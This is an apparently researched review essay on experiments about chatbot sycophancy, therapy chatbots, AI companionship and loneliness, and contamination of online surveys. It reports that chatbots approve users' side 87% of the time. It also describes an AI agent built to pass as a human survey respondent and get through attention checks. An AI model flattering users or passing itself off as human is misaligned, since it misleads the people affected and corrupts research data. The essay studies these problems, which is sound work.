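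The answer could matter a great deal. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, people judged themselves much the same whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI. So suppose that approval has the same effect whoever gives it. The social effect then depends on how much more often the chatbot approves than the person it replaces. Using the live-chat effect of 1.03 points and an AI approval rate of 87%:

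| Adviser the chatbot replaces | Approves | Effect on feeling in the right |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | 39% | (0.87 − 0.39) × 1.03 = +0.49 |
| Supportive friend (invented) | 80% | (0.87 − 0.80) × 1.03 = +0.07 |
| Very loyal friend (invented) | 95% | (0.87 − 0.95) × 1.03 = −0.08 |

This is only a sketch, since a friend's approval may carry more weight than a stranger's, and a friend may know the other side of the story. But it shows that the experiment is compatible with substantial social harm, almost no harm, or a slight benefit.

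Tappin himself still calls the experiment well designed for measuring the effect of a more sycophantic AI against a less sycophantic one. Companies decide how readily their chatbots agree with users, and the right comparison for that decision is with another version of the chatbot rather than with a user's friends. Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that this choice affects people's judgments. But a chatbot instructed to judge each quarrel on its merits would have been a more useful comparison than one that always condemns its users, which no company is likely to sell.

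### Therapy chatbots and the waiting list

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental-health problems. The trial recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. One group got Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and the other went on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group at four and eight weeks.

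A waiting list can inflate a result in several ways. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. Tappin notes that knowing you should be getting treatment and aren't can also be stressful, and some research suggests that waiting lists make symptoms worse. If that happened here, part of the gap between the groups came from harm to the people who waited. Besides the chatbot, the Therabot group also had the daily prompts, the expectation of getting better, and staff who stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot's inappropriate replies 13 times.

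The Therabot trial did not randomly assign anyone to a human therapist, but its publicity suggested a comparison with one. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental-health professional. This claim was based on a questionnaire about the bond between patient and therapist, on which Therabot's users gave scores similar to those from ordinary outpatient therapy. Heinz and colleagues say that future trials should include an active comparison group and test Therabot against the same amount of in-person therapy.

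There is also a good argument for using a waiting list, since many patients do wait for care. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that people wait more than three months on average for mental-health services, and that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment. The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care* reports that nearly 75% of the Therabot group were in no other treatment at the time. For these people, a comparison with no care is realistic. But people on a trial's waiting list have been promised a chatbot, which gives them a reason to hold off on other help that people simply going without care don't have.

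Other trials have used tougher comparisons. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes an early trial in which students used the therapy chatbot Woebot for two weeks while a comparison group received only information. The Woebot group did better on depression by about 0.44 standard deviations, but did not do significantly better on anxiety.

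Kuta and colleagues set a harder test by comparing their therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, and it did no better. They asked the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. The two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. But the trial was small, and a rough interval around that difference extends about 0.4 standard deviations in each direction. The therapy group was also less likely to complete all nine sessions (39%, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group).

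The "no treatment" group in this trial was on a kind of waiting list, because the researchers offered everyone access to the therapy chatbot afterwards as the reward for taking part. They also asked this group not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. That restriction was already unnatural in late 2024. Now, a distressed person who doesn't get a therapy app may well open ChatGPT, and the trial provides no evidence that the app would help them more than ChatGPT would.

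### Fifteen minutes of company

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared spending 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot with spending the same time talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

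| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness as much as another person did, and more than YouTube. They based this on separate tests of whether each group changed. The YouTube group's drop narrowly missed significance, but that doesn't establish that the chatbot group's drop was larger. A rough calculation from their figures puts the chatbot's advantage over YouTube at 3.7 points, with an interval from −1 to 8. The comparison with a human is even less precise, since the data are consistent with an advantage of about 7 points for the human or 6 for the chatbot. Only the chatbot's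 advantage over doing nothing is clear, at about 12 points.

Doing "nothing" was also an unusual comparison. The researchers told people to sit alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, without any device, person or pet, and this made them lonelier. Few people spend their free time like that, so a large part of those 12 points comes from comparing the chatbot with something it rarely replaces.

The groups are small because the researchers excluded more than half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing question at the end about what the survey had asked. Tappin points out that dropping people for answers they gave after the treatment can bias the result, because the treatment may affect who fails. De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included those people.

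Their later experiment with 1,381 people is stronger. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a warm companion and by 2.1 after a chat with a formal assistant running on the same model. It didn't fall among people who spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. This is good evidence that a warm style helps reduce loneliness, at least for the next few minutes. Tappin reports that in the version of the paper published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, the chatbot also beat a journalling exercise.

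The researchers also ran a week-long study. One group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and the other only answered a daily survey that took about a minute and a half. This design comes closest to the ideal comparison, because the second group could spend the time however they liked. After the chats, the chatbot group was significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days.

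But the benefit doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. If it had, the chatbot group should have begun its later sessions less lonely than the comparison group. Over the week, it averaged 36.6 before chatting, while the comparison group's averages on days two, three and five were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1. The chats apparently gave people a short lift that had worn off by the following session. (More people also dropped out of the chatbot group, 23% against 14%, though the main results held when the researchers included them.)

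### Two weeks with a stranger, a chatbot or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether such lifts accumulate over time. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes their preregistered trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted another first-year student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend.

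Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and diary groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. But the chatbot, Sam, improved students' mood compared with the diary, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that people also need to give support, which students did much less with Sam.

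The timing of the questions can explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and that of De Freitas and colleagues, who found that a chatbot beat journalling and matched a stranger. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after a chat, while Li and colleagues compared loneliness before and after the two weeks. Both sets of results are consistent with a chatbot that cheers people up briefly but leaves their underlying loneliness about the same.

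The human alternatives were different too. The stranger in the earlier experiment was another paid online worker whom the participant would never meet. Li and colleagues paired students at the same university, and the pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, according to Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026). A third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. They had been making an acquaintance, which is more valuable than 14 days of text messages. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that Sam may not have been able to remember earlier conversations, which would be a serious handicap in a friend.

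With about 100 students per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for students' starting scores. So it could easily have missed a small advantage of Sam over the diary. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and Dunn suggests that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, who have fewer chances to meet anyone.

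Most chatbot users are also not giving up a friendly peer who has agreed to text them every day. Fisher notes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people are better company than chatbots only when someone asks them to take part. The share of users who would otherwise have had such a partner is close to zero in the weighted sum. The trial is much more useful to a university deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or pair up its new students, because the university can offer either one, and on this evidence it should pair them up.

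### Which comparison suits which decision?

| Question | Suitable comparison | Closest study above |
|---|---|---|
| Should a company make its chatbot less sycophantic? | A less sycophantic version of the same chatbot | Cheng and colleagues, though their alternative was extreme |
| Should a clinic offer a therapy chatbot? | The care, or lack of care, its patients would otherwise get | Kuta and colleagues, for patients who would use ChatGPT |
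| Should a university fund a companion chatbot? | Other things it could fund | Li and colleagues |
| Have chatbots made people lonelier? | Everything that users have given up, in the right proportions | The week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, for a paid daily chat |

Product comparisons are the easiest to do well, because a company can hold everything else constant. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, for example, randomly assigned 160 people to use Woebot with either generative AI or scripted replies. Neither the participants nor the staff running the trial were supposed to know who had which version. This design can show what generative AI adds to Woebot, but not whether Woebot is worth using.

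People make mistakes when they use the answer to one question to answer another. Cheng and colleagues inferred a "societal risk" from a comparison of two chatbots, and Dartmouth compared a chatbot with a waiting list but then likened it to therapists. Lawmakers can make the same mistake. Tappin notes that the EU's ban on manipulative AI depends on what people would otherwise have decided but doesn't define "otherwise".

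### What do chatbots replace?

To answer the question about society, researchers need the shares in the weighted sum, but they have very little data on them. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had had a serious conversation with an AI instead of a person. This is evidence that AI replaces some human conversations, but it doesn't show how often that happens or whether a person would have been available.

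De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people what technology they turned to when they felt lonely. Social media and YouTube were the most common answers, followed by games, films and music, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. If chatbots mainly replace those activities, comparing them with YouTube matters more than comparing them with a friend. But 42 people are far too few to establish what chatbots replace, and people who already use companion apps may have different habits.

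There are better records of how people look for information. Tappin cites data showing that people click through to websites less often when a search engine gives them an AI summary. But such logs can't show what people have stopped doing offline, and people's own accounts depend on memory. Researchers who study social media have faced the same problem and used time-use diaries, short questionnaires sent to people's phones during the day, and deactivation experiments, in which they pay regular users to stop.

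Experimenters could also ask participants, before random assignment, what they would otherwise do with the time, and then report the effect separately for those who say they would have been alone and those who say they would have called someone. People don't always predict their own behaviour well, but even rough answers would be better than the invented 70% and 50% in the example above.

The shares will also change as more people use chatbots. Tappin gives the example of a friend you would once have phoned, who may now be busy talking to a chatbot. A trial that gives chatbots to a few hundred scattered people can't detect this change, because their friends are still free to talk.

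## What do experiments lasting weeks show about loneliness and dependence?

Two randomised trials published in 2026 suggest that AI use makes people slightly lonelier. In France, adults who began having daily personal conversations with an AI became lonelier. In the United States, regular ChatGPT users who stopped for two weeks became less lonely. Two earlier trials had found no clear effect. One of them produced the best-known result in this field, that heavy users of ChatGPT end up lonelier, but the researchers did not randomise how much people used it.

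### Voice, text and the people who chatted most

Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, divided 981 participants into nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of talking to ChatGPT and three kinds of conversation. People typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to a more engaging one. They discussed personal matters, non-personal matters, or whatever they liked. The researchers tracked loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence, and problematic use of ChatGPT.

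In the first version of the paper, the researchers highlighted an apparent benefit of voice chatbots for loneliness. In a revised version, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. About 327 people used each mode, enough for a simple comparison of final scores to reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. A large difference between voice and text is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

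The remaining finding was that people who chose to chat more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot, and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, so this isn't simply because lonely people chatted more. Comparing people who started with the same score deals with much of that problem, so critics of the trial were mostly mistaken to argue that the adjustment was not enough and that the researchers should have analysed the change in each person's score instead.

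Neither method solves two other problems. Questionnaire scores contain random error, so two people with the same starting score may not be equally lonely, and the lonelier one may chat more. Loneliness also changes over a month. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier at the end, and will also have more free evenings to talk to ChatGPT.

The critics instead emphasized that participants were, on average, less lonely after the trial than before it. This is no more reliable as evidence about chatbots, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who join a study when they feel low often feel better a month later anyway.

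When the results first came out, Cathy Fang was also wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. To test that, researchers would have to randomise how long people chat, for example by paying some to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour. Participants in this trial averaged about five minutes a day and none averaged as much as 28, so it provides almost no evidence about people who chat for hours.

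### Replika or the crossword

The 21-day trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano at Princeton, included a group without a chatbot. Its 183 participants had to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games such as Wordle, and uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. Those who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week.

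The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of people's relationships and sense of belonging. But only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, and an estimate of zero would have a confidence interval of about ±0.3. The result is evidence against a large effect in either direction, but not against a rise or fall of 0.1 standard deviations.

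One difference was statistically significant. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and again after two. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The researchers made more than a dozen comparisons of this kind, so it may be a chance result. If it is real, it could be good or bad, depending on whether people respond by calling a friend or opening Replika.

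Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on another finding. The more human qualities people attributed to Replika, the more they said it had affected their relationships, with a correlation of 0.52. However, the researchers did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, and both measures are the same person's ratings. The word-game players showed a weaker correlation (0.33). Attributing human qualities to a word game is unlikely to have affected many players' relationships, so part of the Replika correlation probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires. Scores on the separate social health scale showed no such relationship.

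### Starting daily conversations in France

In the largest trial, which was French, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Those who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

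*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the trial's analysis plan, gives reasons to expect either benefit or harm and specifies a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With so many people, the winner's curse is a minor worry. But very small effects can also be statistically significant in a trial this large, so the agreement between outcomes shows that the direction is probably right but doesn't show that the harm is large.

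It is less clear that the AI caused the harm. Participants had to talk about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for four weeks, and the comparison group had no such task. Dwelling on problems every day might make anyone feel worse, even without a chatbot, and the plan lists rumination as a possible mechanism. Louis Fréget also suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may reinforce grievances and leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. A third group writing a diary on the same topics would have shown whether the harm came from the AI or from dwelling on problems.

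The participants found the conversations pleasant. Osmonbekov writes at the start of his article that they thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the planned question was only how pleasant people found personal conversations with AI. The trial suggests that enjoying the conversations and being less lonely a month later can move in opposite directions.

### Stopping for two weeks

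Both trials just described had people start something. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a deactivation experiment, a method borrowed from social media research in which people stop using a technology. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid a randomly chosen group to give up AI assistants for 14 days. Dora Zhao told Dolan that many researchers had tested what happens when people start using AI, while her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026).

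An extension in each participant's Chrome browser blocked 36 AI websites and checked the person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices, such as a phone. The researchers had no similar check for other AI apps on phones, and relied on participants to admit to using them.

| Outcome | Difference between the groups | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
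| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 | Yes |

(Differences are in standard deviations, comparing the two-week group with the comparison group.)

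Most of these participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking someone for help, such as getting a recipe from a relative or trying out an idea on a colleague. A few participants described this. In 7.7% of the written comments, people mentioned turning to others for help they would otherwise have got from AI, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

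The researchers also found that people who were socialising more after one week were less lonely at the end, which fits the explanation. But they didn't randomly assign people to socialise, so people who were becoming less lonely for some other reason may have socialised more.

The break had no significant effect on mood or on broader measures of well-being. Zhao and colleagues cite other experiments of similar length that found limited evidence of such changes, including one by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025). Kirk's team used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, to vary how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. This avoids the problem in the MIT and OpenAI trial because the researchers control how much each person is exposed to the suspected cause. The results can inform how chatbots are designed, but they don't show whether people would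 be better off without one.

### How can 0.10 be significant in a study planned for 0.30?

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.30 standard deviations. The effect they found was only a third of that size, but they were still right to call it statistically significant.

Suppose they had simply compared the final loneliness scores of the 500 people who finished. The standard error would have been about 0.09, and a difference would have needed to exceed 0.18 to be significant. Most of the variation in those final scores, however, comes from some people having been lonelier than others all along. If researchers know the starting scores, they can predict much of each final score and compare only what is left over. When the starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

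standard error ≈ √(1 − r²) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, here 263 and 237.

| Correlation with starting score | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.090 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.064 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.86 | 0.046 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The published p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045, close to the bottom row. The correlation could have been a little lower than 0.86, because the researchers also combined four later surveys and adjusted for age and other characteristics. Loneliness scores are fairly stable over a few weeks, so this gain in precision is plausible. The French team described its planned 0.06 as conservative in its registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), because the figure leaves out the gain from baseline scores.

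The result is still fragile because the estimate of 0.099 is barely above the smallest difference that could have been significant, about 0.088. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. If the true effect were 0.05, a study this precise would find a significant benefit about one time in five, and those significant estimates would average 0.11. The true effect could easily be half the published estimate but is unlikely to be several times larger, so this result is more informative than a significant estimate of 0.5 from a tiny trial.

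The results also don't show that the benefit grew after people went back to AI. The later estimate of 0.16 has an interval from about 0.03 to 0.30, which easily includes 0.10, and it comes from the 442 people who answered the follow-up.

### Dropout, broken promises and a changed analysis

The comparison group also gave up AI, but only for one day. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that if everyone signed up to give up AI, participants would find it harder to work out which groups were being compared, and similar numbers should drop out of each.

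In the one-day group, 25.7% of people did not complete the final survey, compared with 14.1% in the two-week group. The bonus may explain the difference, since people could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. If the one-day group, which served as the comparison, lost mainly people whose social lives were going well, the remaining people would be lonelier on average, and the two-week break would seem to help even if it didn't.

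If the comparison group had kept as many people as the other group, it would have had about 37 more at the end. By a rough calculation, their absence could explain the whole difference of 0.10 only if they would have ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation less lonely than the people who stayed, after adjusting for starting scores. That is hard to believe, but a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation would explain a third of the difference, and the researchers can correct only for the characteristics they recorded.

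Among people who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group went without AI for the whole assigned period. Among everyone assigned, the figures were 70% and 68%. The researchers rightly kept participants who broke the rules by using AI in their assigned groups, because people who manage two weeks without AI may differ from people who don't. Including them probably made the effect look smaller. If they got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.10/0.81, or 0.12.

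The change of analysis is harder to judge. The researchers preregistered a plan to compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for starting scores. They instead used a model that included every survey and added demographic characteristics. These are sensible choices that many statisticians would recommend, and the team disclosed them. They also report that the planned type of analysis, with weights to correct for dropout, gave estimates similar in size and direction. But with a p-value of 0.028, an estimate of similar size could still fail to reach statistical significance.

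The follow-up data contain a more worrying mismatch. Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the comparison group reported, by 0.43 standard deviations, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records are too imprecise to prove the self-reports wrong. But if people exaggerated how much they had cut down, they may also have exaggerated how much better they felt, and there are no records to check their reports of loneliness against.

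The one-day break doesn't solve this, because by the second day everyone knew whether they were giving up AI for two weeks. At the end, the researchers also asked the two-week group to describe how their social lives had changed. People may also feel good about completing any demanding challenge, and at the follow-up the two-week group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. It would help to add a group that gives up something else for two weeks, such as online video, for the same $80.

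### Following people without assigning them anything

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can last much longer than these trials. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They found that when people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt lonelier.

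That result came from a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Lonely people may turn to chatbots and become somewhat lonelier as a result, or the answer may depend on which questionnaire is used.

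Knowing which change came first is an advantage over a one-off survey, but it doesn't rule out a third cause. A person who moves to a new city may start chatting with an AI in the first month and begin to feel isolated in the third, once the novelty has worn off. The chatbot use would predict the loneliness without having caused it.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for earlier well-being and later use, the researchers found no significant direct link between how much people used the chatbots at the start and their well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through how much people were using chatbots at the second survey. This evidence is weaker than the subtitle's claim that sustained AI companionship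 "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

The researchers measured that use, the time people spent with others, and their well-being in the same second survey, so for the crucial steps the study can't show which came first. Unhappy people who see few friends may use chatbots more, which would produce much the same data. The indirect links were also very small, between 0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations, and 63% of the original participants were missing.

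Some members of this team had previously surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Diyi Yang says the survey found that "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Like the survey on AI use and depression, it can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. The deactivation experiment, of which Yang is also a senior author, is much better evidence for the claim.

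### Do people become dependent?

There is less experimental evidence about dependence than about loneliness. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is difficult to study with a chatbot-free comparison group, because people can't depend on something they have never used, so researchers have to compare different chatbots or different amounts of use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the assigned modes and topics made no significant difference to dependence. Heavier users were more dependent, but as with loneliness, reverse causation may explain the link, because people who feel attached to a chatbot will naturally talk to it more.

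Users' behaviour provides some indirect evidence about dependence. Most of the regular users who finished the deactivation experiment managed two weeks without AI. But the researchers had accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone badly dependent. In the student trial, those who had texted the chatbot were less likely to keep texting afterwards than those who had texted another student, according to UBC Psychology. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached a year later, 108 had stopped using the site. People who had used it mainly for companionship at the start were no more likely than others to have continued.

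This evidence doesn't suggest that ordinary users commonly become unable to stop using chatbots. It also provides little information about the few who might, because they are the least likely to join a study that asks them to give up their chatbot.

### Starting, stopping and what the AI is for

| Trial | People | What the researchers randomised | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Voice or text, and the type of conversation, for four weeks | No significant differences |
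| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika or word games for 21 days | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual for 28 days | Higher with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days or one day without AI | Lower without AI |

The results in the table don't contradict one another. Fang and colleagues compared ways of using a chatbot, so their comparison would not reveal a harm common to all of them. Guingrich and Graziano had too few participants to detect an effect as small as the one in the deactivation experiment. In the two trials that could detect a small effect, more AI use was associated with more loneliness.

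That agreement is encouraging, but the trials tested different things. The French participants added personal conversations with AI, while the Americans mostly gave up its help with errands and work. AI might make people lonelier by encouraging them to dwell on their problems, but that would not explain the American result. If it instead replaces requests for help from other people, there is no obvious reason why a daily chat about feelings should have the same effect. A broader explanation that could fit both results is that time with AI replaces time with people.

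Some of the evidence fits that explanation badly. If each hour with AI displaced some human contact, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. In the deactivation experiment, the benefit did not vary with daily use, although the estimate is imprecise and relies on self-reported use. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes part of people's routines over time, but the experiment did not randomise when people signed up, and early adopters also differ from late ones in other ways.

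Stopping also doesn't exactly reverse the effects of starting. A new user still has friends who expect to hear from them, but after three years of asking ChatGPT instead, a person may have lost the habit of asking anyone, and the friends may have stopped offering help. A two-week break could therefore reveal only part of what has changed. It could also exaggerate the long-run benefit of stopping, if colleagues are happy to help for two weeks but not for a year.

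Other studies, by contrast, found less loneliness among chatbot users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students who got nothing. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports lower loneliness among Replika users than in a comparison group after one, three and five months. A chatbot that urges students to join campus activities might well have a different effect from one that helps them write emails, so an average across all these studies would mean little.

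A better test would block practical requests to AI for one group of regular users and personal conversations for another. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing small favours, the first group should become less lonely, even if its members have never confided in a chatbot. The deactivation experiment included 126 people who said they had never used AI socially. With about 63 of them in each group, it could reliably detect an effect in this subgroup only if the effect was at least about 0.25 standard deviations, two and a half times the effect it found overall.

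## Can these studies be repeated when models and online samples keep changing?

Participants in the French loneliness trial could use any AI tool they liked, so a team that repeated it next year would test newer models on people who have more experience with AI. Researchers can retest most claims about chatbots, but rarely under the same conditions. They also often lack the records needed to tell whether a different result means the first was wrong.

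### When the model changes

Every pill in a drug trial contains the same dose, but a chatbot writes something new for each participant, partly because it picks each word at random from a set of likely ones and partly because people say different things to it. The treatment is therefore a model plus a set of instructions, and a small change to either can matter.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, had OpenAI's o4-mini play 300 invented Americans and asked each to name the country's main military rival. China came up in 86.3% of the answers. When he added one sentence telling the model never to answer negatively about China, the figure fell to 11.7%.

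The same instructions can also work differently on another model, as Chen and colleagues found when they told chatbots to use information. Even with a plain instruction to persuade, Grok had about half the effect of GPT in their second experiment. If another team repeats a persuasion study with a new model and finds half the original effect, the first estimate may have been too high, or the new model may be less persuasive.

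Companies regularly replace their models, sometimes before researchers have published studies of them. Researchers can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, but most people use commercial products such as ChatGPT. Companies can also change the instructions and features they add to those products without telling researchers.

Repeating a study on the same model tests whether the original result was right. Testing the same claim on a new model shows whether it applies to the chatbots people use now, which usually matters more for policy. The best design does both by randomly assigning people to the old model or the new one within a single experiment. If the old model still produces the original effect and the new one doesn't, the change of model is probably why.

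| Record to archive | For an exact repeat | For a test on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date, or a copy of its files | The same, to run the old model alongside the new one |
| Instructions | Full text, including parts that vary between participants | Full text, plus the purpose of each part |
| Settings | Randomness, length limits, web search, memory | The same, where the new model allows it |
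| Transcripts | To check that the new conversations resemble the old ones | To measure how the new model's replies differ |
| Survey | Questions, recruitment, payment and exclusion rules | The same |

Transcripts are the most useful of these once a model is no longer available. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can send the original participants' opening messages to a new model and count, for example, how often it takes the user's side. This works only for the first exchange, since people would have answered the new model's replies differently. Transcripts about loneliness or family quarrels are too personal to post online, so outsiders may need to apply for access.

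Even if researchers could preserve a model perfectly, people's experience with AI would still have changed since the original study. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, point out that experience with AI, or just the suspicion that it is present, can change how participants behave. Someone who argued with a chatbot for the first time in 2024 may have been impressed by the breadth of its answers, and may be less impressed today.

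### Who is answering the questions?

Many chatbot experiments recruit people through paid online panels such as Prolific. Some panel members take so many surveys that they recognise the standard questions. Others paste in answers from a chatbot, and some respondents may be bots.

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent to show that AI can complete online surveys while passing as a person. For each survey, he gave it an invented age, income and education, along with a record of its earlier answers to keep its responses consistent. It could also move the mouse and make plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks (20 kinds, repeated 300 times each). It declined 97.7% of requests to do things that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Completing a survey cost about five cents, while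 a typical survey pays $1.50.

These figures show what AI respondents can do, but not how many there are. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without running the part of the program that operates a survey page. He also didn't try to get his AI respondent onto a panel and keep it there. This is the main objection Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise in *Reply to Westwood*, because panels check identities and track members' behaviour over many surveys. Their objection is sound, although the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, one of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

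Several studies have tried to measure directly how often AI produces the answers in online samples. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked participants whether they had used AI to write answers. Rilla and colleagues counted people who copied or pasted on one page of a pilot study. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded keystrokes and looked for answers that participants could not have typed. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people observed in person, then applied the five best to seven panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for fully automated respondents in a sample of 5,200 from 10 platforms.

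| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues | Copying or pasting, Prolific | 45% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they used AI for written answers, Prolific | 34% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Answers typed elsewhere or by AI, Prolific | About 9% |
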